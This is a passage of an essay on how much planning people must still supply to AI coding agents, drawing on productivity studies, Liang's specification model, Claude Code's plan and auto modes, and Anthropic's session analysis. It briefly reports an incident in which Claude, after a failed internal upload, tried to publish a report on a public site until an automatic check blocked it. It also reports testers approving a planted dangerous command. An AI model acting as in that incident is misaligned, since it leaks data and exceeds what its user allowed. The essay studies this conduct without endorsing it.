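Gonzalez's point does apply to the last of those rules. A program can't carry out "whoever is in most pain" until the owner says who rates the pain and on what scale, whether last week's rating still counts, and what happens when two patients give the same number. With those details added, her paragraph may be as long as the code. So a specification approaches the length of the program where the agent can't fill in the details, and can be far shorter everywhere else. This is close to Liang's position, and both depend on what the agent already knows.

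Length is also a poor measure of the person's effort, because the person needn't write the document. Gonzalez suspects an AI wrote much of Symphony's specification and calls it "slop", but blames the hurry to deliver and thinks a person in the same hurry would have produced slop too. An essay on specifications from O'Reilly, the technical publisher, recommends having one agent draft the smallest specification that would let another agent do the job safely, with open questions marked, and a different agent check it for contradictions and gaps. The person must still read the result, because a specification can be precise and still describe something other than what its owner meant. But checking a page about cancellations takes much less time than writing it.

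Better drafting can't answer Gonzalez's further objection that agents can't read minds, and that even a mind reader could do little for someone whose own thoughts are confused.

### Wants that take shape during the work

The writer Venkatesh Rao had a fairly clear idea of his project, which was to turn his old blog into a permanent archive with Claude's help. In *Intentions have a surprising amount of detail*, he estimates that he still made hundreds of decisions over 16 sessions, not counting thousands of absent-minded clicks on "approve". He found he had opinions at every level, from the architecture down to small matters of taste. The things he didn't care about were also spread across levels, so he couldn't pick one level and hand over everything below it. He thinks the goal isn't fully defined until the project is finished.

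The computer scientist Fred Brooks had reached a similar conclusion 40 years earlier in *No Silver Bullet* (1986), which divides the difficulty of software into two parts. Essential complexity comes from the software itself, from its data, its rules and how they fit together. Accidental complexity comes from the tools, such as awkward programming languages and slow computers. Brooks argued that past gains had come from removing accidental complexity and that this would bring diminishing returns. Removing all accidental work can't make programmers ten times as productive unless it takes up more than nine-tenths of their effort. He thought most of the remaining difficulty lay in "deciding what to say, not saying it."

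Brooks also thought that clients usually don't know which questions they will have to answer, and that they can't specify a modern program completely and correctly until they have tried some versions of it.

The clinic's waiting list shows why. Suppose the agent decides to offer each free slot by text message. Someone then has to decide how long a patient has to reply before the offer goes to the next person. The owner couldn't have settled this in her first instruction, because the question arises only if the system sends texts. She may not have a preference until she sees a slot go unfilled while the system waits for a reply from someone who is asleep, so even an agent that knew everything she wanted on the first day wouldn't know how long to wait.

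To cover every possibility beforehand, she would have to answer many questions that never come up. If ten yes-or-no questions come up in sequence, and each answer changes the next question, a plan for every path needs 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 answers, of which she will use only ten. Some of her answers would also be guesses about how she will feel when she sees the thing working.

But by the same arithmetic, reacting is much less work for the owner than planning. If she waits for each question to arise, she answers only ten. Brooks himself recommended something similar, which was to build a rough prototype, let the client try it, and revise. In 1986 programmers had to build every prototype, whereas an agent can now produce several while the owner sees a patient. She tries the waiting list, says that ten minutes is too short, and goes back to work. Rao calls it a myth that one prompt can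 produce anything complex that people care about. He may well be right, but a project that needs 20 prompts can still take only an hour of somebody's day. His argument shows that the person has to stay available, which need not take up much of their time.

Reacting to drafts has drawbacks too. O'Reilly's essay describes how a quick first prompt leads to rounds of reviewing, clarifying and retesting, with somebody deciding each time whether the result matches the real goal. People also discover only the preferences that a draft's flaws reveal. The owner will notice an ugly calendar at once but may well miss the standard cancellation fee. The essay recommends more specification at the start for work that is easy to define and test, and less for exploratory work.

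Price also affects how many decisions people insist on making. Brooks says companies in the 1950s and 1960s rejected ready-made payroll software because their procedures were too particular. Someone buying a $2 million computer in 1960 could afford another $250,000 for a custom program. By the 1980s an office machine cost $50,000 and custom software was too expensive by comparison, so buyers changed their payroll procedures to suit the package. The clinic owner could likewise accept the standard 24-hour cancellation rule, and then she would have nothing to explain.

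Agents make custom work cheaper. Rao notes that people now build elaborately personal software that nobody would have paid for before. He compares himself to a film director with complete creative control, and he enjoys the work, so some of his hundreds of decisions were part of what he wanted from the project. Someone who only needed a readable archive could have skipped many of them. If custom work keeps getting cheaper, people may choose to spend more time directing agents even if the agents don't need it.

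Brooks also did not show that people must do the essential part. Work is essential in his sense if the problem requires it, whoever does it. Essential work includes designing and testing the program's structure as well as deciding what the program is for, and agents already choose databases, divide programs into parts and write tests.

### Deciding, executing and delivering

In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) develop Brooks's idea by describing software work as a sandwich with three layers. At the top, people decide what to build, which includes framing the problem, specifying and planning. In the middle, they execute by designing and writing the program. At the bottom, they deliver it, which covers testing, verification, integration and maintenance. A team moves back and forth between the layers and needs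 to understand the system and the business in all of them. They argue that AI has reduced the work in the middle layer, but that greater capability alone won't reduce it in the other two.

Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2019 review in which developers spent between 9% and 61% of their time coding, depending on the study. If AI reduced coding time to zero and changed nothing else, developers would work about 1.1 times as fast at the low end (1 / 0.91) and 2.6 times as fast at the high end (1 / 0.39). Agents also debug and write tests, so the gains could be larger. But supervising agents takes effort, and they mention the developer Simon Willison, who is mentally exhausted by 11 in the morning from doing it.

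Proponents of this view accept that agents will take over more and more decisions, but they don't expect people's role in high-level decisions to shrink. They reason that once every company can delegate a decision to AI, making it well no longer gives any of them an advantage, and human judgment becomes valuable for the higher-level decisions that agents can't yet make. Because software keeps getting more complex, they see no limit to this shift.

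This view is difficult to test because whichever decisions people still make can be described as the higher ones. To be testable, it has to predict that human choices at the new, higher level make a measurable difference. A company with many similar products could let agents choose what to build next for a randomly selected half, while people choose for the rest. If the agent-led products kept as many customers after a year, and the people who had stopped choosing weren't improving results somewhere else, the claim would be false for that company. A simpler check would use records of people overruling an agent's plan. If those changes once improved results and no longer do, human judgment has stopped adding value at that level, but it may have started adding value at the next one up, which would need its own test.

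The reasoning also has a gap. When every competitor has the same agent, its decisions don't set any of them apart, but something other than human judgment might, such as better data, more money or a stronger agent. The argument also assumes competition, and the clinic owner isn't trying to beat anyone with her waiting list.

As people move to higher-level decisions, they may also make fewer of them. If each product decision governs ten feature decisions, a team that leaves the feature decisions to agents makes a tenth as many decisions, unless it builds ten times as many products. People could keep moving to higher-level decisions forever while the human effort behind each piece of software falls toward zero.

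### What "Writing Code vs. Shipping Code" measured

Narayanan and Kapoor's main quantitative evidence is *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), the study behind MIT Sloan's article on coding and final output. The economists combined public records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, with Microsoft's data on who used its Copilot tools. They identified users of other agents from traces in the public records, such as a settings file for Claude Code.

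They matched each developer who adopted a tool with someone who had been about as active on the same date one year earlier. Matching within the same year would have been risky because many apparent non-users may have been using AI privately. They tracked weekly output from 11 weeks before adoption to 30 weeks after, and the table gives the increases in weeks 21 to 30. A commit is a saved set of changes, a pull request is a change proposed for review, and a release is a published version of the software.

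| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the developer | Agents working alone | All three, as a multiple of output before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured | 1.3 |

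The last column adds the separate effects together. Narayanan and Kapoor quote an eightfold rise in code alongside 30% more releases, but those figures come from different columns. The eightfold rise came from agents working alongside developers and goes with a 20% increase in releases, while the 30% increase goes with the 17-fold rise in code. In both cases, releases grew far less than code.

Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage below with human effort that stays fixed. If the stage below produces A times as much as before, the next stage's output is multiplied by

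[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ measures how heavily a stage depends on the one below, and σ measures how easily extra material from below can replace human effort. The autocomplete results fit best with θ at about 0.75 and σ at about 0.25, so ρ is −3. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. The model predicts that this would multiply files by 1.54, and the observed figure was 1.51. With these values, even unlimited code would multiply files by at most 1.59.

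Agents working alongside developers multiplied the number of files by 2.87, well above that limit. The economists think this is because these agents also help with the later stages, while autocomplete doesn't. They conclude that the bottleneck is moving up the chain and that the gap may narrow. This weakens the study as evidence that some of the work will always need people. The economists also assume that the fixed ingredient in their model is human effort, but they didn't observe whether people spend it on deciding, reviewing or packaging.

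Other explanations could account for part of the gap. Agents write wordier code, which inflates the line counts, but that can't explain why commits more than doubled while releases rose by a fifth. Releases also lag behind code, and their increase built up gradually over the 30 weeks. A count of releases would also miss the change if a team that publishes once a month put twice as much into each release. The release figures are based on far fewer people, because the economists had to drop everyone who hadn't published anything in the 11 weeks before adoption. The estimates range from 29% more releases for users of Claude Code to roughly no change for users of OpenAI's Codex.

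The table has no release figure for agents working alone because they couldn't publish a release themselves. This last step depended on permission as well as ability, and a developer could grant that permission without improving the agent.

There may also have been little demand for more software. The number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026. Yet the total number of ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months didn't rise, and the share with fewer than ten ratings grew from about 79% to 86%. Either the extra apps weren't much good or people had no attention to spare for them, and the study doesn't show which. In a footnote to *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that software for companies has more room to grow, since it doesn't compete for people's free time.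 The app figures may still be the part of the study that best supports their view. Producing code more easily doesn't help a developer who picks an app nobody wants, and Narayanan and Kapoor place that choice in their top layer.

### A company that doubled its output

One company kept more of the gain. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software business whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their merged pull requests within a year. The records cover 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

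Because developers adopted AI tools at different times, He and colleagues could compare each person's output before and after adoption with that of coworkers in the same months. On that basis, they attribute a roughly 1.5-fold increase to each developer's own use of AI. The rest of the increase affected everyone at once, and AI may have caused some or all of it too. Developers weren't simply splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet a public target, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change didn't rise.

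This doesn't contradict Demirer and colleagues, who found a 2.5-fold increase at the same stage. The study by He and colleagues didn't measure what customers used or what the added code was worth, but it did track reviewing, which is part of the delivery layer that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to resist automation. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share with a written review comment from a person fell from about 39% to about 21%. Each reviewer was handling twice as many pull requests, so people were still a bottleneck, and the company responded by letting more of the work bypass them.

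A flat reversal rate is weak evidence that this did no harm, because somebody has to notice a fault before anyone reverses the change, and fewer people were looking. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on software that customers build for themselves, describes a physicist who found an invalid calculation in an agent's code after it passed its numerical tests. The paper also cites earlier work by He and others, in which a gain in speed came with a lasting rise in the complexity of the code. He and colleagues themselves claim only that quality didn't drop suddenly.

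Their data are less informative about the top layer. Pull requests that added features roughly doubled per developer, but the records don't show whether people decided on many more features or left more of those decisions to agents. Managers had the largest proportional gain from adopting AI, about 86%. He and colleagues think AI let managers who had been writing little code contribute again. A manager who already knows what to build may no longer have to explain it to an engineer.

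### Whether people must decide or should decide

Besides pointing to bottlenecks, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that somebody has to be accountable for what a team delivers. They say today's AI is so unreliable that shipping important software without fully testing and understanding it could destroy a company. Even if AI becomes reliable, they argue, societies can still choose to keep people accountable through norms, law and policy. The two compare the engineer of the future to a crane operator, who controls the machine while it does the heavy lifting.

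The argument from reliability is that people must decide because the work would go badly without them, and it weakens as agents improve. Better agents can't refute the argument from law and norms, which is that people should decide. But that argument doesn't establish what will happen, and the "won't" in the essay's title is a forecast. Whether people keep control depends on whether companies and governments keep insisting on it when doing so is expensive.

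Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep making the decisions. Liability law and industry regulation already demand a good deal of human responsibility, and they think stories about unsupervised agents deleting company databases make the news because such carelessness is unusual. They also say that nobody has good data on how common poorly supervised use is. The company that He and colleagues studied is one example, and it isn't reassuring. By the end of the study, people weren't reviewing about a third of the pull requests, and they approved about half of all pull requests without writing a comment. This didn't require engineers to break any rules, because the company had begun to let software approve some changes.

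Being accountable doesn't determine how much work a person does. If the booking system sends a patient the wrong bill, the clinic's owner will get the complaint whether or not she read the billing rule. Business owners already answer for decisions their employees make. Liability gives her a reason to check bills, but only while checking costs less than the errors it would prevent. If a wrong bill costs her $200 and happens once in 1,000 bookings, it is worth spending up to 20 cents to check each booking. At once in 100,000, it is worth only a fifth of a cent, and it makes sense for her to stop. A law that made her read every bill would keep her busy however good the agent became, but she would be doing that work because the law required it.

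People may need to make some decisions themselves even if an agent would make no errors. An agent might predict perfectly that the person in charge of appointments would give a free slot to the patient in most pain. A patient who lost out could still object that no person had chosen that rule. The person in charge can answer this objection by choosing the rule herself, which takes a few minutes and covers every slot that opens up afterward.

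## The view that direction is a skill agents will learn

People who expect human planning to shrink to almost nothing think agents will learn to make decisions as the people they work for would. The clinic's owner may want to choose the waiting-list rule herself, but few decisions in a project matter to her that much, and she would gladly leave the rest to an agent that made them as she would.

In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic suggests that even research taste may be an ability that models lack for a time and then acquire, as they did with explaining jokes and solving linguistic riddles. Research taste means being able to pick worthwhile problems, tell sound results from unsound ones and notice when an approach is failing.

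Part of Anthropic's evidence is Claude's record on open-ended coding tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like. Claude succeeded at 76% of them in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another instance of Claude graded the sessions and counted one as a success only if the agent clearly finished the job without needing corrections. The engineers may also have been giving Claude different tasks by May. Anthropic concedes that more computing power and data might not produce the judgment of a great researcher, in which case progress would need a new idea.

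The comparison with jokes covers only part of direction. Explaining a joke is a skill that a model can learn from other people's examples, but direction also depends on facts such as the clinic's cancellation rule, which an agent can't deduce by reasoning alone. For human effort to approach zero, agents would have to become better judges and also obtain such facts with little help from people. Five mechanisms could help.

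### Better guesses from training

Agents learn some requirements in training. For example, a model trained on thousands of booking systems will prevent double bookings without being told to.

Standing instructions are getting shorter, which is one sign of progress. In a February 2026 interview transcribed by Versolexis, Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, advised people with long instruction files to delete them and add lines back only when the model went wrong. He expected them to need fewer lines with each new model. Willison's notes on a later talk about Claude Code record that Anthropic had recently cut the tool's built-in instructions by 80%. According to the same notes, adding examples to such instructions is no longer good practice with the newest models, and lists of prohibitions can make the results worse.

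Built-in instructions mostly cover what users have in common, so cutting them shows that models have learned more about what users share. Training can't teach a model how a particular user differs from others. Suppose 60% of clinics charge for cancelling within 24 hours and the other 40% have various other rules. An agent that knows these proportions but nothing else about a particular clinic can guess its rule correctly at most 60% of the time, however capable the model is.

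### Reading what people have already written down

The agent can do better than 60% if it looks at the clinic's own records. Companies are starting to keep records for agents to consult. Anthropic's *Claude Code plan mode as the default starting point*, a lesson for software teams, recommends saving every approved plan alongside the code so that later sessions can check the work against it. It also describes connecting Claude to the systems where a company already keeps its tickets and requirements.

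An agent can also find out who knows the answer. According to Cherny, Claude commonly looks up which engineer last changed a piece of code and asks them a question on Slack. The person who set the task does nothing, but the engineer who replies still does some of the directing, so total human effort falls by less than the first person's effort does.

Records contain only what somebody wrote down. According to Anthropic's lesson, engineers have traditionally kept the details of how they will make a change in their heads, or at most in a comment on a ticket. One of Cherny's interviewers described founders who have a complete picture of their product and get perhaps 50 times as much done with Claude Code, while their engineers, who lack that picture, get five times as much done. Those numbers are impressions, but they illustrate how much useful context may never be written down.

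Records can also mislead. If the clinic's owner waived a fee last spring because a patient shouted at her, her emails may not show whether she was following a policy or making an exception.

### Learning during the task

An agent that learns as it works is the exception that Liang thinks likeliest to break the model. In Liang's example, the novelty fraction falls as 1/t, where t counts the decisions so far. The agent is certain to need help with the first decision, has a one-in-two chance of needing it with the second, and so on. Over E decisions, the person supplies

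H_spec = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/E ≈ ln E + 0.58

For 5,000 decisions, that comes to about 9 units of specification, compared with 1,500 if the novelty fraction stays at 0.3. Doubling the number of decisions adds only 0.7 of a unit to the 9.

The saving depends on how fast the agent learns and on whether it ever stops improving.

| Novelty fraction | Specification for 5,000 decisions | For 50,000 decisions |
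|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.3 | 1,500 | 15,000 |
| Falls as 1/√t | 140 | 446 |
| Falls as 1/t, but never below 0.01 | 54 | 504 |
| Falls as 1/t | 9 | 11 |

In the third row, experience never helps with one decision in a hundred, which is enough to make effort grow almost in proportion to the task again. Liang offers 1/t as an illustration and has no measurements of how fast agents learn. Somebody would also still have to check the work. At Liang's usual rate of 0.05 units per decision, checking would take 250 units for a system that took 9 units to explain.

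Liang notes that current agents don't update their weights during a task (weights are the numbers a model learns in training). They have to record what they learn in the text they are working from or in notes. jc-aiwiki's *reflecting on a year of claude code*, a set of notes on a video that Anthropic released in June 2026, describes how the Claude Code team does this. When Claude makes a mistake, a speaker who appears to be Cherny corrects it and also has Claude add the lesson to its instruction file or turn it into a reusable skill, so that later sessions start with it.

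These notes take up part of the limited text a model can work with at once. Releasebot's *Claude Code Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists a December change to an error message, which now names instruction files when they take up the most space.

What an agent learns from one decision also helps only with later decisions that resemble it. An agent that has learned who may cancel for free can apply the rule to the clinic's invoices, but it won't know any more about how the owner wants to handle insurance claims.

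### One goal that settles many decisions

Some instructions cover several decisions. If the owner says that patients in the most pain come first, the agent can decide who gets a slot that opens up. It can also infer that it should hold some slots back for urgent cases, but not how many.

Liang expects such instructions to slow the growth of effort only a little. The effect depends on how much each instruction leaves open. For example, a project might start with one decision that leads to ten smaller ones, each of which leads to ten more, and so on for four levels, making 11,111 decisions in all. Once the person has explained a decision, the agent can work out some of the ten directly below it, along with everything that follows from those, but it has to ask about the rest.

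| Decisions left open out of each ten | Explanations needed for 11,111 decisions | With one more level (111,111 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 31 | 63 |
| 5 | 781 | 3,906 |
| 10 | 11,111 | 111,111 |

If five of every ten decisions stay open, a project ten times larger needs five times as much explaining. If two stay open, it needs twice as much, and if only one does, it needs a single extra explanation. When k of every ten stay open and k is at least two, effort grows roughly as E raised to the power log₁₀ k, which is 0.70 for five and 0.30 for two. Liang's main result excludes this kind of growth, which falls between constant and proportional effort. Achieving it requires an agent that can infer most of what a goal implies, but the agent doesn't have to be perfect.

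Cherny gave an example of this kind of delegation. An engineer on his team gave Claude a specification for Claude Code's plugins feature and told it to use a project board. Claude divided the work into tickets and started other agents, which picked up the tickets and worked over a weekend without human intervention. The feature was released in nearly the form the agents produced. The example shows that people can step away while agents work, but Cherny didn't say how long the specification was or how much thought went into it, so we can't tell how much people must explain beforehand.

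Many house rules don't follow from any goal. The owner might say the clinic should reward loyalty, but an agent can't work out from this that loyalty begins after five years rather than four.

### Drafts for the person to choose from

The owner may recognise the rule she wants more easily than she can state it. If an agent shows her eight drafts that are equally likely to be right, her choice gives the agent log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information, because each bit halves the number of possibilities.

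In the earlier example, the agent couldn't guess four of the clinic's decisions, which took three bits each, or 12 bits in total. The owner could settle them by picking one option from each of four lists of eight. If the agent instead built complete booking systems and asked her to pick one, it would have to build 2¹² = 4,096 to cover every combination. So the agent has to know which decisions to ask about, and that is part of planning.

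Producing drafts now takes very little time. Cherny said that he could try 20 prototypes in a couple of hours, where he would once have built three in two weeks. Choosing one of 20 prototypes conveys at most 4.3 bits of information. Claude Code's small animated progress indicator went through perhaps 50 to 100 versions, about 80% of which never reached users. Someone had to look at many versions to find a pleasant one, though no one had to write a specification for it.

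A user's answer conveys less information when it is easier to predict. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude asks them to approve, but only 3% of its requests for permission to take a single action. At those rates, an answer conveys up to 0.96 bits of information about a plan and up to 0.19 bits about a permission request.

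In practice people may convey even less, because they stop reading the agent's requests. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it, and among those who had already seen 50 or more requests, about 5% refused. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had less to lose in a test environment than they would have had on their own projects. Still, the result suggests that an agent should ask people to choose only when the options differ in ways they can see and care about.

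### The clinic with all five mechanisms

Together, the mechanisms could save the clinic's owner most of her work. The agent already gets the ordinary decisions right from its training and finds the opening hours on her website. It learns from her emails that she waives the fee for long-standing patients and asks new ones to phone first. From last year's appointment book, it calculates how many urgent patients the clinic would have turned away if it had held back one, two or three slots each day. She picks two and adds that patients in the most pain come first. The agent saves her answers, and when she later opens a second branch, it asks only whether anything should be different there.

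She has spent a few minutes on a system that might once have taken weeks of meetings. The example works only if she kept good records and the agent read them correctly, and she still has to check whether it did.

### Plan mode and a forecast from February 2026

Claude Code's plan mode offers a way to test how quickly agents are learning to direct their own work, because it makes the agent wait until a person approves its plan. Ronacher (2025) found in *What Actually Is Claude Code’s Plan Mode?* that the mode is mostly a short set of extra instructions. They tell the agent to explore the code, ask questions and write its plan in a text file, without changing anything else. The user then sees a screen for approving the plan. The agent can also enter the mode by itself.

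A widely repeated forecast about plan mode comes from Cherny's February interview. Alastair (2026), in *Inside Claude Code With Its Creator Boris Cherny*, dates the episode to 17 February and summarises the forecast as plan mode having about a month left. The exchange itself is less definite. An interviewer asked whether, in six months, the model might work things out on its own, so that people wouldn't need to prompt so explicitly. Cherny replied, "Maybe in a month." The next line is about no longer needing plan mode in a month, but Versolexis's machine-made transcript attributes it to an interviewer in one place and to Cherny in another. Cherny then said that plan mode "probably has a limited lifespan."

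So the month originally referred to explicit prompting, although Cherny didn't object when the conversation moved to plan mode. He said he started about 80% of his own sessions in plan mode. Later in the interview, he admitted he had been wrong about how long Claude Code would stay in the terminal.

If Cherny's answer was a forecast that plan mode would disappear in a month, it was wrong, because plan mode was still in use more than nine months later. Anthropic's lesson, still online in late August, taught engineers to begin their sessions in plan mode, and the company's product manual, *Choose a permission mode*, still listed the mode in September. The release notes for 9 November describe a change to how some sessions handle an approved plan (Anthropic, 2026). An update that Releasebot first recorded on 3 December makes sessions in the code editor VS Code reopen in plan mode if they were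 left in it. xAI's *plan mode* (2026) documents a similar approval step in that company's coding agent.

Cherny's habits did change, but it took longer than a month. The notes on the June video describe him running everything in auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions so that the user doesn't have to. According to the team, newer models "don't need that planning step anymore." Anthropic had introduced the mode on 24 March, five weeks after the interview, in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). In August it became the default for individual and team subscribers.

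However, auto mode mainly removes the need to approve each action, and people can combine it with plan mode. A user can approve a plan and then let Claude carry it out without further prompts, which Anthropic's lesson recommends for routine work once a team has good tests and safeguards. Auto mode also makes Claude more likely to keep working instead of stopping to ask clarifying questions. This saves the user effort even when Claude guesses wrong, so fewer questions in auto mode wouldn't show that agents had become better planners.

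A feature can also persist out of habit, so it matters whether plan mode improves results. Runpod's *is plan mode worth it?* compared results with and without plan mode on 22 coding tasks, using two Claude models from early 2026. Plan mode cost more, took longer and didn't improve accuracy. On one task, adding a command to a tool called uv, the agent scored 95 in eight minutes without a plan and 97 in about 12 minutes with one. The test is evidence about whether the agent needs a plan, but because the tasks were fixed in advance, it can't show whether a plan helps people discover what they want.

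In *Plan Mode Is A Trap*, Kellogg (2026) describes giving 10 to 15 job candidates the same programming exercise and finding that those who planned longer wrote longer and more complicated implementations. Kellogg doesn't know whether planning led them to add features they didn't need or whether the less confident candidates planned more.

The 39% rejection rate is better evidence that people still have something to contribute. Users rejected that share of the plans they saw in August 2026, months after the Claude Code team had stopped seeing a need for the planning step. Some may only have wanted a small change, since users request one by choosing "keep planning." People probably also use plan mode more for jobs where they expect trouble. But if people no longer needed the planning step, they should reject far fewer plans.

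### When the agent sets the goals

If agents eventually plan so well that the person contributes nothing, critics can object that such an agent has replaced the person's plan with its own. Liang excludes agents that pursue their own goals from the model because they don't need human specification. But specification effort is zero both when an agent knows everything its owner wants and when it never considers what she wants, so a measure of effort can't distinguish between the two.

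Agents already depart from people's plans in small ways. In an incident Anthropic describes, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. This would have completed the upload but leaked the report. An automatic check blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do.

The best reply to the objection is that who thinks of a goal matters less than what the decision to pursue it depends on. An experienced receptionist might think of a waiting-list rule that the clinic's owner had never considered. The rule still serves the owner's plan if the receptionist chose it because of what the owner cares about and would drop it if the owner objected.

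People could test an agent in the same way by giving it the records of two clinics whose owners have different priorities and asking it to write a waiting-list rule for each, with no explanation from either owner. If the rules differ in line with the owners' priorities, the agent is drawing on what the owners want. If it writes the same rule for both, the rule probably came from its training. Liang's M, the part of a person's intent that the agent can infer, is high in the first case and low in the second.

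This reply is weaker when people don't yet know what they want, because an agent that writes every draft also influences which preferences they form. If the owner sees only booking systems that favour whoever has waited longest, she may come to believe that this was her own view, and her approval will reveal little about what she would otherwise have chosen. The agent could show her systems built on other principles, but she would have to spend time comparing them. She would also have to be willing to overrule the agent, and people with a veto often don't use it, as with the testers who approved dangerous commands.

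Choosing research problems is difficult in a different way, because the agent may have no existing plan to replace. A laboratory may have no opinion about its next problem except that it should lead to progress. Letting the agent choose would be like hiring a research director, who gets a general purpose and a budget and answers for the results. Stating the purpose takes the same effort for ten projects as for ten thousand, but making sure that the agent still serves it takes more effort as the projects multiply, unless the laboratory can learn enough by checking a small sample.

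## Who does the planning when people use coding agents

People currently do most of the planning, and agents carry out most of the work. In its June 2026 study of Claude Code, Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. In the average session, people made about 70% of the planning decisions but only about 20% of the execution decisions.

All three views are consistent with those figures. People will do a lot of planning if they have to supply whatever the agent can't guess, or if some decisions are theirs to make regardless. If agents can learn to plan, they may not have finished learning. The views differ on what will happen to the 70% as models improve and how many of those decisions people had to make themselves.

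### How Anthropic counted decisions

A model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) read each transcript and listed the meaningful decisions in it. It labelled each decision as planning or execution and credited it to the person or to Claude. Every session therefore has two scores, the person's share of the planning and their share of the execution. To protect users' privacy, no researcher read the individual sessions.

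56% of the sessions consisted of writing, fixing or testing code or coordinating other agents. Another 17% were about running software, for example deploying or monitoring it. In 14%, people were planning a change or finding out how a system worked, and the remaining 13% produced data analysis or prose.

Anthropic could check some of the model's labels against automatic records. For example, more than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or changing code did contain code changes. But no automatic record shows who made a decision. The classifiers agreed with a stronger model on most sessions. Anthropic warns that sessions may be too long and complex for people's labels to be a reliable standard. Some decisions are also hard to credit to one side. If Claude proposes three approaches and the person picks one, both have contributed.

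The average also gives a short session as much weight as a long one. Suppose nine people each ask for a small change that involves five planning decisions, and each makes four of them. A tenth person hands over a project with 55 planning decisions and makes 11 of them. The average human share across the ten sessions is 74%, but people make only 47 of the 100 decisions.

Real sessions may show the same pattern, because Claude does more work per prompt when it does the planning. Each prompt led to about 16 actions where Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions, and about eight where the person made over 80% of the execution decisions. This doesn't establish that handing over the planning causes Claude to do more per prompt, since people may hand it over mainly on long jobs. Claude averaged more than 100 actions per prompt in about 2% of sessions, and more than 500 in about one in 2,300.

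### The sessions Anthropic left out

The study covers conversations with Claude Code in a terminal, on Claude's website or in the desktop app. It excludes runs that a person or program starts with a single prompt, and use through other companies' programming tools and automated systems. Anthropic says a substantial share of activity happens without such conversations.

People probably make fewer decisions during an unattended run, though they may have made them earlier, as Cherny does when he writes the loops that prompt Claude. The 70% comes from sessions in which a person stayed to talk to the agent, where one would expect people to be planning.

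A study of terminal sessions would miss any planning people do in Slack, and for some teams that gap could be large. Willison (2026), in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, reports that Claude Tag, which lets colleagues work with Claude in Slack, was producing 65% of the Claude Code team's product engineering pull requests by July. However, the people who build Claude Code are not typical users.

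### Whether the human share is falling

A steady fall in the human share of planning would be good evidence that agents are learning to direct themselves. The main report gives only an average for the seven months, which doesn't show whether the share changed.

The mix of work did change. Sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% of the total, while writing and data analysis together roughly doubled to about 20%. If people made 60% of the planning decisions in repairs and 75% in everything else, the smaller share of repairs would raise the average by about two percentage points, even if nothing changed within either kind of work. That is too small to hide a large fall in the share of planning decisions people make.

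It would be harder to account for people giving agents bigger tasks. Anthropic estimates from freelance job postings that the value of the average session rose by 27% over the period. If agents take over the decisions people used to make, and people move on to larger projects with new decisions, the human share could stay at 70% for years. To detect the change, Anthropic would have to follow the same kind of request over time, for example by counting the decisions people make when they ask successive models for a booking system.

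The closest thing to a trend comes from Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, according to Anthropic's February study of agent autonomy. Staff were also getting more practice with the tool, so the model doesn't account for all of the improvement.

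### What experts get out of a prompt

Anthropic also had the model rate each person's expertise at the task on a five-point scale. The rating doesn't depend on job title. An accountant who has never used Python can count as an expert by telling Claude exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and noticing when it mishandles the month-end close. A senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust counts as a beginner.

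| | Novice | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per prompt | 5 | 12 (expert) |
| Words of output per prompt | 600 | 3,200 (expert) |
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after running into trouble | 4% | 15% (expert) |
| Gave up after running into trouble, with no code written | 19% | 5–7% (everyone else) |

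A success counts as verified if the model classifies the person's aim as achieved and also detects hard evidence, such as passing tests, a saved change that matches the request, or the person's explicit confirmation. Most of the improvement comes between novice and intermediate, so a working knowledge of the subject is enough to get most of it.

The first two rows probably overstate the effect of expertise. After adjusting for the kind of work, its value, the month, the person's occupation and the model, Anthropic found that each step up the expertise scale was associated with 9% more actions and 13% more output. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that comes to about 1.4 times as many actions (1.09⁴) and 1.6 times as much output (1.13⁴), compared with 2.4 and 5.3 times before adjustment. Most of the difference between novices and experts is therefore associated with the other factors.

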